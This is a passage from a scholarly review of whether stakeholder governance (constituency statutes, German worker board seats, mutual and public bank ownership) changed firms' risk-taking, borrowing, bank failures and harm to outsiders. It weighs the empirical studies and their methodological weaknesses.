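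The loan study probably suffers less from this than most. Margins fell by almost as much in the first year after adoption as in later years, so the effect on early adopters was not changing much when they served as the comparison group. Gao and colleagues also matched each company under a statute with a company based in the same state and industry but incorporated in a state that never adopted a statute, and the estimate was nearly identical (−0.139). Delaware still has great influence on the main result, because more than half of the companies in the sample are incorporated there. When they left Delaware out, the estimated effect grew to about 20%.

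Baker has since applied current methods to the wider group of antitakeover laws in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (2025). Contrary to most published research, he found little evidence that the statutes had any consistent effect on what firms did. He thinks lawyers could have predicted this, because the statutes added little to the powerful defense boards already had once courts had approved the poison pill.

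If Baker is right, takeover statutes could not have made loans cheaper, which removes one objection to the loan study. But it would also weaken confidence in the usual method, which had found wide-ranging effects for those statutes. And it would be odd if allowing directors to consider lenders had a large effect when statutes that directly obstructed takeovers had almost none.

### Which findings hold up

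These problems affect the buyout study least, because it counts what directors wrote into contracts and does not depend on adoption dates or a comparison group. It supports the skeptics, but it covers only sales, not daily management, and only companies large enough to interest a buyer.

Among the statistical findings, the fall in loan margins has held up under the most checks. Companies covered by the statutes probably became somewhat safer borrowers, but it is much less certain that directors' wider duties were the reason. The rise in patents is plausible, but as with loan margins, neighboring laws could explain it, and it lacks comparable supporting evidence. The studies of accounts and openness suggest that outsiders received less information, but they overlap heavily in data and period, so they confirm each other less than independent studies would. The tax studies conflict, so together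 they don't support a conclusion either way.

These results neither support nor refute the claim that constituency statutes made firms more careful about harm to strangers.

A better test would fix the list of outcomes in advance, correct for the number of outcomes tested, compare adopting states only with states that had not yet adopted, and control for each takeover law separately. It would measure spending on maintenance, inspection and safety staff as well as loans. Texas and Nebraska would be especially useful to study because they passed their statutes in 2006 and 2007, long after the takeover wave had ended, so their companies are less likely to have received several new defenses at once. Louisiana would allow a test of the opposite change, since its directors lost the permission to consider other stakeholders in 2015, although the state rewrote the rest of its corporate code at the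 same time.

A study limited to these three states, the cleanest cases, might have too few companies to detect a change in borrowing costs, let alone in the chance of a disaster. Few large public companies incorporate in Nebraska or Louisiana, and Bebchuk and colleagues found only one suitable buyout in Louisiana in the fifteen years before the state repealed its statute.

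## Did worker seats on boards change risk and investment?

Skeptics argue that directors follow the people who elect them. Codetermination is a more direct test of this than constituency statutes, because it lets workers elect some of the directors. If the skeptics are right, companies with worker directors should invest, borrow or treat their staff differently from similar companies without them. German law has twice set a cutoff for worker representation, at a workforce of 2,000 in 1976 and at a founding date in 1994, and much of the best evidence comes from comparing companies on either side.

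### What the casting vote leaves to workers

Germany introduced worker directors in three steps (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, *Labor in the Boardroom*, 2020). Full parity came in 1951 for coal, steel and mining companies with more than 1,000 employees, followed by the one-third rule in 1952 and near-parity for the largest companies in 1976. The supervisory board appoints managers and sets their pay, and many company charters require it to approve large investments. Worker directors therefore vote on who runs the company and, in many cases, which large projects go ahead, both of which strongly affect its risks.

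Because the chair has a casting vote under the 1976 Act, ten shareholder directors who agree can approve a dangerous project even if all ten worker directors vote against it. Shareholder directors in coal and steel companies have no casting vote, so they cannot approve a project on their own.

In practice, workers have more influence than the casting vote suggests. Lin, Schmid and Xuan (2016), in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage*, note that worker directors tend to vote together while shareholders often disagree. If one shareholder representative sides with the workers, they have a majority of 11 to 9. Petry (2018), in *Mandatory Worker Representation on the Board and Its Effect on Shareholder Wealth*, adds that reappointing the managers takes two thirds of the board. On a board of twenty that means 14 votes, including at least four from the workers' side. If mediation fails,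 the Act lets a simple majority and finally the casting vote settle the matter, so workers can make a reappointment slow and embarrassing but can't block it on their own. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired Volkswagen's supervisory board, said he had never known anyone at a German company to survive ten labor votes against him.

A chief executive who wants another term therefore has a reason to keep the worker directors content, even on projects they cannot block. Worker directors may also influence pay. Bigus and Grahn (2026) conclude that codetermination leads companies to give chief executives longer-term incentives. That would weaken one of the skeptics' arguments, because pay is part of what aligns managers with shareholders' interests. But if the incentives are stock options, their value still rises with risk, even if the payout is years away.

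### Companies founded on either side of a date

Until 1994, nearly every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In late May they agreed to exempt companies of that size that registered on or after August 10, 1994, and to keep the rule permanently for older ones. Similar small companies that registered shortly before and after that date have therefore had different board rules ever since.

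Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared stock corporations registered in the two years before the cutoff with those registered in the two years after it. They also used difference-in-differences to account for the small difference in age, with private limited companies, whose rules did not change, as the comparison group. They found no sign that founders, who had only weeks to react to the compromise, had delayed registering to escape the rule. Among small listed companies, workers held 29.9% of board seats in the older group and 3.0% in the younger one.

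Worker seats on boards had little effect on wages. After allowing for differences between workers, companies with worker directors paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more. Chance could easily explain that gap, and the main estimates rule out one above about 4%. Pay did not rise more with productivity at these companies either. In both groups, a company that produced 10% more per worker paid about 0.7% more.

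Critics expected worker directors to discourage investment through what economists call hold-up, in which workers claim part of an investment's return after the company has made it. A machine might cost 100 and bring in 120 after materials and ordinary wages. Once installed, it would fetch only 40 secondhand, so the other 80 depends on the workers' cooperation. If workers can claim 10% of that 80, the company keeps 112 and buys the machine. If board seats let them claim 30%, the company would keep only 96 and would not buy it. Jensen and Meckling predicted in 1979 that codetermined firms would have trouble raising capital and that the country would produce less as a result.

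The 1994 comparison suggests the opposite. Companies with worker directors had roughly 56% to 80% more fixed assets, such as buildings, machines and patents, per worker, though the estimates are so imprecise that the true difference could be close to zero. An earlier version of the study, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), used a larger sample and found that these companies had 40% to 50% more total fixed assets and 16% to 21% higher output per worker. In the final version, the gain in output per worker was only 2% to 8%, which could be due to chance. The evidence is fairly strong that giving workers a minority of seats did not hold back investment, but much weaker on how much it increased investment. Jensen and Meckling were also describing firms that workers had gained control of, and a third of the seats does not give workers control.

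Worker directors may favor investment because new machines keep a plant open. Berthold Huber, a worker representative on the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, said in 2004 that shared governance aimed to safeguard the company in the long term through investment and innovation. A less flattering possibility is that workers and managers both prefer to keep money in the firm rather than pay dividends, a preference the data do not record. Little can be inferred from either motive about the safety of the plant's neighbors. New equipment might replace a corroded pipe or double the amount of chlorine on site, and the accounts would record both as fixed assets.

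The study's closest measure of serious risk is company survival. About half of the stock corporations still existed twenty years after their founding, with or without worker directors, and the researchers found no detectable difference in bankruptcies. Supporters of wider duties expect worker directors to resist projects that threaten the company's survival, and this result is modest evidence against that view. But the test was weak, because most of these companies were small and workers held only a third of the seats.

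### Steadier jobs and less steady profits

Studies of the 1976 Act look at larger companies, where workers went from a third of the seats, or none, to half.

An employer can promise not to lay people off in a slump, but once the slump arrives it may be cheaper to break the promise. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, propose that worker directors make the promise believable because they take part in decisions about layoffs. The researchers followed workplaces in Germany from 1990 to 2008. They identified downturns in each industry using only other companies' workplaces, so that a company's own mistakes would not count as a downturn.

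White-collar and skilled blue-collar employees were protected from layoffs in a downturn at companies where workers held half the board seats, but not at other companies. In exchange, the protected employees earned about 3.3% less. This lower pay fits poorly with Pagano and Volpin's theory that managers win workers' loyalty by paying generous wages.

Unskilled workers at the same companies had no such protection. Kim and colleagues found no unskilled blue-collar workers among the labor representatives on the boards, and they think this is why. If they are right, worker directors protect the groups they come from rather than everyone with a stake in the company. Neighbors, who have no vote and do not work there, should then expect even less protection.

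Job guarantees turn wages into a fixed cost. Consider a company with sales of 100, materials costing 30, wages of 50 and other fixed costs of 10, which earns a profit of 10. Sales then fall by a tenth, and spending on materials falls with them to 27:

Staff cut by a tenth: 90 − 27 − 45 − 10 = 8

All staff kept: 90 − 27 − 50 − 10 = 3

Profit falls by 70% at the company that keeps its staff and by 20% at the other. Economists call this sensitivity operating leverage. If employees accept 3.3% less pay in return for the guarantee, wages fall to 48.35, and the company earns 11.65 in a normal year and 4.65 in a bad one. Shareholders then earn the same on average at both companies if about one year in three is bad.

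Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern in the data. Operating profits and market values fell further in industry downturns at companies with parity boards, where workers hold half the seats. Over good and bad years together, shareholders did no better or worse than at other companies. In *Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees*, Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp (2025) found a similar shift when the 1976 Act first took effect. Affected companies' labor costs moved less with their revenue, especially in industries where workers often change jobs, and their operating leverage rose. Because the two studies cover different decades and reach compatible results, this is one of the better-supported effects of codetermination.

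The worker seats therefore made jobs safer but profits riskier, so whether they appear to reduce or increase risk depends on whether a study measures only layoffs or only profits in a slump.

### More debt on better terms

Lin and colleagues found that companies with parity boards borrowed more, although workers might be expected to oppose debt because it makes bankruptcy more likely. They studied 103 companies in Germany with 1,500 to 2,500 employees from 2005 to 2013. Debt, as a share of debt plus shareholders' equity, was slightly more than ten percentage points higher at companies just above the threshold of 2,000 employees than at those just below it. They found no such jump at false thresholds such as 1,500 or 2,500. They also found that when the 1976 Act was introduced, debt rose by about five percentage points more at companies that had to give workers half the seats than at similarly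 sized companies that did not.

The proposed explanation is that workers and banks both want the firm to survive because both hold fixed claims on it. Worker directors monitor managers from inside, so banks need to do less monitoring themselves and lend on better terms. Companies with parity boards paid interest margins about 1.5 percentage points lower, and their loans ran longer and carried fewer conditions. They also made fewer acquisitions, and investors reacted better to the ones they made. Their cash flows and profits were steadier.

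Companies with steadier earnings can carry more debt at the same risk. A company that never earns less than 60 a year can safely promise its lenders 60, and if cautious directors raise that minimum to 80, it can safely promise 80. Worker directors might therefore make a company's earnings steadier while its debts grow, leaving its chance of bankruptcy unchanged.

Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at companies that already had a bank among their shareholders, where the bank could monitor the managers. Worker seats had no effect on debt in these companies. A tax reform announced around the turn of the century then made it cheaper for German banks to sell their shareholdings. Among 62 companies with bank owners, only those without parity boards reduced their debt afterward. Company size alone can't easily explain this pattern.

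Gorton and Schmid (2002) instead explain the extra debt as the shareholders' defense against worker power, because debt commits the company to pay out cash that workers might otherwise claim. Lin and colleagues reply that debt taken on for this reason should not come with cheaper loans. That is a good answer, but their evidence on interest margins comes from only 61 companies of all sizes, so it does not compare companies just above and below the threshold.

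Petry's more basic objection is that companies could plan around the threshold once they knew about it, so those just above 2,000 employees may differ from those just below in ways that also affect debt. Lin and colleagues found no crowding of companies below the threshold, and their results from the introduction of the Act depend less on the two groups being comparable. Still, the 2019 version of the 1994 study found no clear effect of worker seats on debt or its cost. A third of the seats may be too few to reassure a bank, or the effect at the larger companies may be less robust than it looks.

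The finding of steadier profits also seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that profits fell further in downturns. Both could be right if parity boards avoid risky acquisitions in ordinary years and keep paying their staff in bad ones.

If worker directors make a company a safer borrower, its owners may have it borrow more, which leaves outsiders slightly worse protected against a catastrophe. Suppose a company with 100 of assets raises its debts from 50 to 60 because its banks now trust it more. Its shareholders then have only 40 to lose in a disaster instead of 50, and any secured lenders take more of what is left before the victims receive anything.

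### Pensions and share prices

Worker directors have a clearer reason to reduce risk when workers bear it. Heusel, in *Employee Representation and the Risk of Corporate Pension Plans*, found that German companies with parity boards took less risk in both funding and investing their pension plans. Risky pension investments resemble the gambles described earlier. If they do well, the company has to contribute less, but if both the plan and the company fail, pensioners may lose what they were owed. This is probably the plainest case of a wider board curbing risk-shifting, and it protected people who were represented on the board.

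Investors expected the 1976 Act to cost shareholders money. Petry examined the share prices of 476 German companies, 124 of them affected by the Act, around 11 announcements between 1974 and 1979. When the government published the first draft, shares in companies certain to be affected fell by 1.5% relative to the others. Later announcements had smaller effects or none. Shares in companies close to the Act's threshold did not react, which suggests that investors expected those companies to stay below it.

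Gorton and Schmid found a far larger loss, with market value 26% lower at companies where workers held half the seats than where they held a third. They compared companies years after the Act, when many other differences could have developed between them. Petry's figure is more believable because it measures investors' reaction to the news itself, although it reflects only what they expected at the time.

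Even a real fall in share prices would not prove that worker directors made companies less valuable overall, because shares can fall either when a board wastes money or when it stops gambling with its lenders' money. In the earlier example of a firm with debts of 80, a gamble made shareholders 15 better off and lenders 25 worse off. If investors learned that the board would refuse such gambles, the shares would fall even though the company as a whole became more valuable.

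### Finland, Norway and France

Studies from other countries mostly concern minority seats and find small effects. In 1991 Finland gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared companies above and below that size before and after the change. According to an overview by Jäger and colleagues, wages rose by 1.6%, which could be chance. The rate at which workers left and became jobless fell by two percentage points, which is consistent with the German evidence on job protection. Workers became moderately more satisfied, but sick leave did not change. In Norway, Blandhol, Mogstad, Nilsson and Vestad (2020) found that board representation had no effect on wages.

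*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer 2026), a review of this research, reports that Finnish companies with worker representation became, if anything, more productive and were no less likely to survive. Finnish employers and workers negotiate the form of representation, which often involves sharing information rather than voting. A recent study found similar results at large French companies, which had to add worker directors in 2015, even though French labor relations are much more hostile. This makes it less likely that worker directors are harmless only where managers and unions already get along.

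Jäger and Schoefer call codetermination a "moderate institution" that neither raises wages much nor deters investment. With Shakked Noy, they studied ten major reforms in 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019 and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or the growth of output per person. These estimates are imprecise because there were few reforms and countries did not adopt them at random. They are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest gain or loss.

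### Why the effects are small

Jäger and Schoefer attribute these limited effects partly to workers' lack of power. Most codetermination laws give workers too few votes to win, and worker representatives say in interviews that they have little influence except over immediate working conditions. If so, a stronger form of codetermination might do more, but there is little careful evidence from coal and steel, where shareholders have no casting vote. Jan Svejnar estimated in 1981 that the 1951 law raised average wages in those industries by about 6%, but his industry-wide figures cannot separate the law's effect from other changes in the same industries. His result also contrasts with the 3.3% wage cut that Kim and colleagues found.

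The second reason is that many European workers already have a say without a seat on the board. Surveys find that employers without formal codetermination consult their staff on major decisions almost as much as employers with it. Board seats might therefore matter more in countries like the United States, where managers consult workers less. They might also work worse there, if worker directors and managers treated each other as opponents.

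The third reason is that unions, industry-wide wage agreements and strict labor laws may already solve the problems that worker directors could address. Jäger and colleagues call this the most speculative of the three, because studies have not found larger effects where wage agreements cover fewer workers. The 1994 study found no such difference across German industries.

The first explanation probably matters most for risk. The effects that do appear are on layoffs and pensions, which workers care about strongly and for which shareholders can be compensated, for example through lower wages. Shareholders get no such compensation for heavy spending to prevent a rare disaster, unless workers are willing to pay for it.

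### Disasters outside the data

None of these studies measures rare disasters, and their methods would mostly miss them. If each firm had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe each year, Lin and colleagues' 385 yearly observations around the 2,000-employee threshold would contain about 0.4 catastrophes on average.

The 1994 study also leaves out railways and electricity, water and waste companies, because the law exempted many of them or governments had recently owned them. These are among the industries where an accident can do the most harm to outsiders. Both studies also use a standard technique called winsorizing, which replaces the top and bottom 1% of values with less extreme ones. This keeps a few unusual companies from distorting the average, but it means a company that lost almost everything is counted as having lost a lot.

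German workers may also influence safety through works councils, which employees elect at each workplace and which have rights over occupational safety. Nearly all of the companies in the study by Lin and colleagues had one. The comparison between parity boards and others therefore shows only what board seats add to a works council, not the full effect of worker participation on safety.

Jäger and Schoefer list financial performance, innovation and workers' own experience among the questions researchers still have to settle, but not harm to people outside the firm. Accident records and the emissions fraud at Volkswagen, where workers hold half the board seats, are more closely related to such harm than wages or loan margins are.

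## Did banks with stakeholder boards fare better in financial crises?

Bank failures are the closest thing to a catastrophe that researchers can count. About 5.7% of small, local community banks in the US failed between 2007 and 2013 (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025, *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*). At that rate, a sample of a thousand banks contains enough failures to compare different kinds of board.

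Others also bear much of the loss when a bank fails. In the United States, the deposit insurer bears most of the cost, while limited liability and the chance of a government rescue cap what shareholders lose. Most failures are not catastrophes, because the insurer can pay for them. They become catastrophic when many banks make the same bad loans at once, and businesses that never dealt with those banks lose their credit or their customers.

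### Capital, loans and share prices

Leung and colleagues studied the effect of constituency statutes on 939 listed American bank holding companies from 1986 to 2012, 166 of which came under a new statute. Their main measure of risk was how much a bank's share price swung from day to day. After a bank came under a statute, these swings shrank by 6.6% of the average, and the part that the stock market and interest rates could not explain shrank by 7.9%. The Z-score, which compares a bank's profits and capital with its volatility and is higher for safer banks, rose by 15.4%.

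The Z-score adds less evidence than it seems to. Balla and colleagues calculate it from the volatility of a bank's earnings, so it measures how large a loss, relative to the bank's normal swings in earnings, would wipe out its capital. Leung and colleagues use the volatility of the share price instead, so their score rises automatically when their first measure falls.

Two other measures are more relevant to a crisis. The estimated chance of default fell by 1.8 percentage points, and the chance that a bank's shares would plunge during a general crash in bank shares fell by 3.3 points, compared with an average of 13.3%. The second measure reflects how badly a crash would hurt the bank and doesn't include the harm its failure would do to others.

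Leung and colleagues then asked how the banks had become safer. Capital, which averaged 8.9% of assets, rose by about 0.6 percentage points, or roughly $108 million at an average bank. This fits the earlier finding that banks under these statutes bought back fewer shares. Total lending did not change, but the share of assets in late or non-paying loans fell by 16.3% and interest margins fell by 3.1%. They conclude that the banks had moved to safer borrowers, who pay less for their loans. Closer monitoring of the same kinds of borrowers would have improved the loans without lowering margins.

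Profits did not change on average, but they rose by about 0.18% of assets a year at banks whose shares were riskier than those of other banks their size. If that is right, some of the risks these banks gave up had been bad for their own shareholders too.

In their last test, Leung and colleagues compared banks' share returns in real crises. They matched each bank that had come under a statute before the crisis with a bank of similar size in a neighboring state without one. In 1998, when financial markets fell sharply, the 88 banks with statutes had share returns 6.5 to 9.7 percentage points higher than their matches, depending on the dates used. In the crisis of 2007–09, the difference was 13.8 to 33.8 points, but only 42 banks with statutes were left to compare.

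### How far to trust the bank study

Using early adopters as a comparison group is less of a problem here. The effect on banks grew over time, with capital up by about 0.25 points in the year of the statute and 0.9 points from the second year on, so comparisons with early adopters would tend to understate it.

Leung and colleagues also accounted for other takeover laws more thoroughly than most studies do. They controlled separately for three kinds, none of which had a significant effect on bank risk, but not for poison pill laws. Stakeholder statutes that cover all board decisions reduced risk, while those that apply only when control of the company is at stake had little effect. That is hard to explain if the statutes worked mainly as a takeover defense.

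Other results are less reassuring. Leaving out banks incorporated in Delaware made the fall in share-price volatility statistically insignificant, although the Z-score result held. In the loan-margin study by Gao and colleagues, leaving out Delaware strengthened the effect. When Leung and colleagues compared banks with similar ones across a state border, volatility fell by about a fifth, three times as much as in the main estimate. It is difficult to believe that an unenforceable permission to consider stakeholders had so large an effect within a year.

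There is also some doubt about which banks the statutes covered. Leung and colleagues treat Georgia, Maryland and Tennessee as adopters, although companies there must opt in, and also North Carolina and Virginia, whose statutes Bebchuk and colleagues could not verify. These five states supply 43 of the 166 banks. Such errors normally make an effect harder to detect rather than create a false one. But they matter for the evidence on bad loans, which begins only in 1990 and includes just 31 banks that came under a statute. Most of the banks that came under one after 1990 were in Maryland or North Carolina. The improvement in loans also shrank and was no longer statistically significant from the second year on.

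The gap in the 2007–09 crisis looks too large for the changes that supposedly caused it. Suppose a bank loses 4% of its assets:

Capital of 8.9%: 4 ÷ 8.9 = 45% of capital lost

Capital of 9.8%: 4 ÷ 9.8 = 41% of capital lost

The extra capital saves shareholders about four points. Safer loans would add to that saving, but in ordinary years the difference in bad loans was only about 0.2% of assets, worth roughly another two points. Unless that difference widened enormously in the crisis, something else about the 42 banks must explain much of the gap. They earned more from fees than their matches and were based in more populous states. Leung and colleagues also found that the banks were not significantly less likely to take government rescue money, and that credit ratings did not significantly improve after a statute passed.

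The rise in capital is the most believable of these results, because it comes from the banks' accounts and grew steadily after the statutes passed, while the size of the advantage during the crises is the least believable.

### Boards that shareholders could control

If shareholders gain from risk, banks that served their shareholders well should have done badly in 2008. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, studied the share returns of large banks around the world from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, which most experts would have called better governed, generally did worse. Banks that relied on short-term money-market borrowing also did worse, while those with more capital and deposits did better.

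The banks whose shares had risen most in 2006 lost the most in the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz think the most likely explanation is that these banks had taken risks that the market rewarded until they led to losses. In slides for a 2012 talk, Stulz added that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were already closer to default in 2006, and that no theory implies a better-governed bank should take less risk. The published paper, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), reports that these banks also cut their lending more during the crisis, which hurt their borrowers as well as their shareholders.

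This supports the argument that shareholders and the public want different amounts of risk from a bank. It doesn't show that the boards knowingly took excessive risks with other people's money, since shareholders also lost heavily and may have misjudged the housing market, as almost everyone did. Share returns are also an imperfect measure of safety. In an earlier version of *The credit crisis around the globe*, Beltratti and Stulz found that banks under powerful supervisors had lower returns, perhaps because the supervisors made them raise capital at their shareholders' expense.

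Ferreira, Kershaw and colleagues (2021), in *Management insulation and bank failures*, used a measure that does not depend on share prices. They read the charters and bylaws of 276 American banks and worked out how long a determined majority of shareholders would need to take control of each board. At about three quarters of the banks, shareholders elected only some of the directors each year, which is supposed to slow a takeover of the board. But many of these banks also gave shareholders a faster route to control, such as a right to dismiss directors without cause or to add new seats and fill them. Shareholders would have needed two annual meetings to take control at only about 37% of the banks.

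In 2008 and 2009, 56% of the 276 banks studied took capital from the government's main rescue program. Banks whose managers had been hardest to remove in 2003 were at least 18 percentage points less likely to take it, partly because they more often turned the money down. Among banks approved for a rescue, those with well-protected managers were about 28 percentage points more likely to refuse.

A bank might refuse rescue money because it was healthy or because the money came with limits on executives' pay. Ferreira and colleagues tested the second explanation by checking whether banks with protected managers applied less often. They did, but the difference was small and could be chance. Counting banks as failures if they were too weak to qualify for rescue money widened the gap to 33 to 35 points, which also suggests that the protected banks were in better shape.

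Banks choose their own charters, so Ferreira and colleagues do not claim that protection from shareholders caused the difference. They also found no link between protection and either profits or share returns. Leung and colleagues found almost the reverse, as banks under constituency statutes had better share returns in the crisis but were not clearly less likely to need a rescue. Both studies link protection from shareholders to safer banks, but on different measures, so neither confirms the other's result.

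Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a manager whose career depends on one bank wants less risk than shareholders who own many companies. Skeptics of wider duties would say this manager wants a quiet life. At a bank, that self-interest may protect the public even if the manager has no concern for it.

### Savings banks without shareholders

American savings institutions, known as thrifts, allow a better comparison because some have shareholders and others do not, yet all follow the same regulations. Thrifts mostly take deposits and lend for home mortgages. A stock thrift is an ordinary company with shareholders, while a mutual thrift has no shares and keeps its profits for the benefit of depositors.

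The depositors of a mutual thrift can often vote for its directors, but they usually ignore the election or sign their votes over to the managers. In some savings banks, the trustees choose their own successors. Nobody can buy a mutual to replace its managers, so they can run it largely for their own benefit. Economists in the 1960s worried that they would overpay themselves and work inefficiently. But managers lose their jobs if the mutual fails and, because they have no share options, gain little if a risky loan pays off.

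Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that stock thrifts had more variable profits than mutuals from 1982 to 1988, when hundreds of American thrifts were failing. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership then bought riskier assets, and their profits became more variable. Esty's *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997) follows two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It made large payments to its controlling shareholders before eventually failing. This is a clear example of risk-shifting, though a single pair of thrifts proves little.

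Balla and colleagues repeated the comparison for the housing crash, using 1,160 thrifts with less than $10 billion in assets, 743 of them mutuals. Between 2007 and 2013, 2.3% of the mutuals and 11.5% of the stock thrifts failed. Part of the difference came from the thrifts' finances and the local economy. With those held at their averages, treating every mutual as a stock thrift would raise the chance of failure from about 2.5% to 4.4%.

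This adjusted gap probably understates the effect of ownership, because ownership also affected the thrifts' finances. During the boom, mutuals increased their lending to property developers and builders less than stock thrifts did. This was the only kind of lending that predicted failure; home mortgages, the thrifts' ordinary business, did not. About a quarter of the thrifts with more than a fifth of their assets in developer loans failed.

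Owners and managers choose whether a bank converts to stock ownership, so ambitious managers may convert because they already want to take risks. Esty's evidence on conversions can't rule this out. Still, the pattern held in two crises twenty years apart, and Balla and colleagues measured failures rather than share prices. Together these make it the strongest evidence that a bank takes fewer dangerous risks when no shareholders stand to gain from them.

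Mutual banks' caution seems to come from their managers' incentives. Their boards have no broader legal duty toward their neighbors or the financial system that could explain it.

### Spain's cajas and Germany's public banks

Having no shareholders was not enough to keep Spain's savings banks, the *cajas*, safe. Their surplus went to charitable foundations, and local politicians, depositors, employees and the founding institutions all sent representatives to their governing bodies, so few banks anywhere had a wider set of stakeholders. The cajas grew to about half of the Spanish financial system, according to Santos (2014), who argues that the housing boom hid serious flaws in how they were governed.

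By the end of 2008, Spanish lenders had almost €500 billion in outstanding loans to developers and builders, about half of the country's annual output. The cajas then did much worse than Spain's large commercial banks. Many had to merge or accept a rescue, and the state took over others, as the London School of Economics recounts in *Addressing a significant 'hidden' factor behind Spain's failed banks* (2017).

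Some cajas did far better than others. Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, found that real estate's share of loans ranged from 13% to 44% across cajas in 2007. By July 2009, the share of loans that had gone bad ranged from 1.75% to 7.4%. Neither the rules for appointing the board nor the number of seats held by politicians clearly explained the difference.

Cajas' bad loans were related to their chairmen's backgrounds. Cuñat and Garicano collected the careers of the chairmen of most cajas over nine years and weighted each by his time in office. Cajas whose chairmen had no banking experience had about one percentage point more bad loans, against a sample average of 4% to 5%. The bad-loan rate was about another point higher if the chairman had no postgraduate education, and 0.8 points higher if he had been an elected politician. These cajas had not earned higher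 profits during the boom, so they do not look like banks that made a good bet and were unlucky.

The sample was small, and a third factor could explain both the choice of chairmen and the bad loans. Cuñat and Garicano also left out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, the first caja that the Bank of Spain had to take over, because its 17.3% bad-loan rate came from stricter accounting. Including it makes the result for postgraduate education statistically insignificant, but makes cajas that gave politicians seats meant for other groups look much worse. The case against political boards therefore depends partly on whether the sample includes this caja.

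A senior Spanish official told the London School of Economics that the research had contributed to reforms that made caja boards more professional and independent.

Some of Germany's public banks also did badly. State governments and regional savings banks owned several of the country's largest banks, the *Landesbanken*, and politicians sat on their supervisory boards. Several lost heavily on securities backed by American mortgages, and state governments had to rescue some of them. Public ownership did not guarantee caution, but it is harder to tell whether the politicians on the boards were to blame, because private German banks such as Hypo Real Estate needed rescuing too.

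### Who wanted the risk, and who understood it

American mutual thrifts were much safer than their rivals and the cajas were much more dangerous, although neither had shareholders pressing for profit. One difference is that politicians wanted the cajas to take risks. Cuñat and Garicano cite a study by García-Cestona and Surroca (2007), which found that cajas controlled by public authorities put regional development ahead of profit. A politician can gain jobs and popularity from a building boom, and does not have to repay the loans if it ends badly. Managers of mutual thrifts faced no comparable pressure.

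The mutuals also had an easier job, because a thrift manager who wanted to avoid trouble could keep lending to local homebuyers, which turned out to be fairly safe. Caution protected a thrift even if nobody on its board understood complex finance. The German public banks that bought American mortgage securities and the cajas that lent heavily to developers took risks that their boards needed some expertise to judge. Employees, depositors and mayors on a board may all prefer safety and still approve a dangerous loan because they do not recognize the danger.

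Supervision explains less than one might expect. Thrifts under the federal Office of Thrift Supervision failed at a rate of 7.2%, compared with 2.8% for the rest, but the gap disappeared once Balla and colleagues accounted for the thrifts' characteristics. Among the agency's thrifts, 12.7% of those with shareholders failed, compared with 2.9% of the mutuals. Beltratti and Stulz also found no systematic evidence that banks under stronger regulation did better. Banks did do better in countries that restricted their activities, though perhaps only because the rules kept them out of the markets that collapsed.

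These results support the first view, that wider duties make firms more cautious, as far as motive is concerned. Owners who profit from risk do push banks to take more of it, and banks without such owners have failed less often, except where politicians took the owners' place. There is much less evidence that changing directors' *duties* has the same effect. It comes from one study, whose most believable result is a modest rise in capital.

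The skeptics were right that boards respond more to rewards and control than to legal language. But they expected managers free of shareholder pressure to serve themselves at others' expense, and such managers have often run safer banks. The Spanish evidence on chairmen lends some support to advocates of a narrow duty for directors to understand a particular danger, though it does not show whether personal liability would help.

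Managers' fear of losing their jobs protects the public less outside banking, because a chemical company, unlike most banks, can harm outsiders while it is still solvent. It can spend decades running a small risk of poisoning a town, and its managers may retire before anything happens.

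## Did stakeholder governance reduce accidents, pollution and fraud?

Records of injuries, toxic releases and legal violations are a better measure of the harm industrial companies do than bank failures are, and American agencies have collected all three for decades. But researchers have apparently never used them to test the effects of constituency statutes.

Timing may be one reason. American factories first had to report their toxic releases for 1987, when Ohio and several other states already had these statutes and many others were about to pass them. A study would therefore have only a few years of data from before most of the laws were passed.

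The closest evidence on fraud comes from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that companies became slower to report losses after the statutes passed. They did not count frauds, though, and slow reporting is usually legal.

### What worker representatives can influence

Research on worker directors has the same gap. Jäger and colleagues note that studies of codetermination often can't measure workplace health and safety. In surveys they collect, about 30% of Finnish worker directors say they can improve working conditions, and fewer than 5% say they can affect strategy. Swedish managing directors describe worker directors as completely inactive when the board discusses strategy.

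Working conditions, such as machine guards and protective clothing, mainly affect workers' safety, while strategic choices, such as how much chlorine a plant stores and how close it is to a town, also affect the safety of people living nearby. If the surveys are accurate, we would expect worker directors to do more for the people inside the plant than for those living beside it.

Two German studies suggest that worker representatives also care about the environment. Scholz and Vitols, in *Board-level codetermination*, built an index of how strong worker representation is at each company. Companies with higher scores were more likely to adopt policies that Scholz and Vitols call "substantive", such as reduction targets. But a company can adopt a target and miss it, and the index does not measure pollution.

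*Works Councils and Environmental Investment* (2002) found that German companies invested more in local environmental quality where works councils were active, and the link was strongest where the councils took up environmental matters themselves. One possible explanation is that a company may spend less on the local environment than even its owners and employees would like, and employees often live near the plant and breathe what it emits. That explanation covers only local pollution, since employees have no special reason to object to a chemical that drifts 500 miles away. The councils also did not necessarily cause the spending, because managers who already cared about pollution may have invited their councils to help.

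American factories produce about 30 billion pounds of hazardous chemical waste a year, and about a tenth of it ends up in the air, water or soil. Workers may have a reason to tolerate some of this pollution. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), a paper on unions and toxic waste, points out that workers suffer from these releases but also do the dangerous and costly work of preventing them.

### Coal miners and the power to stop work

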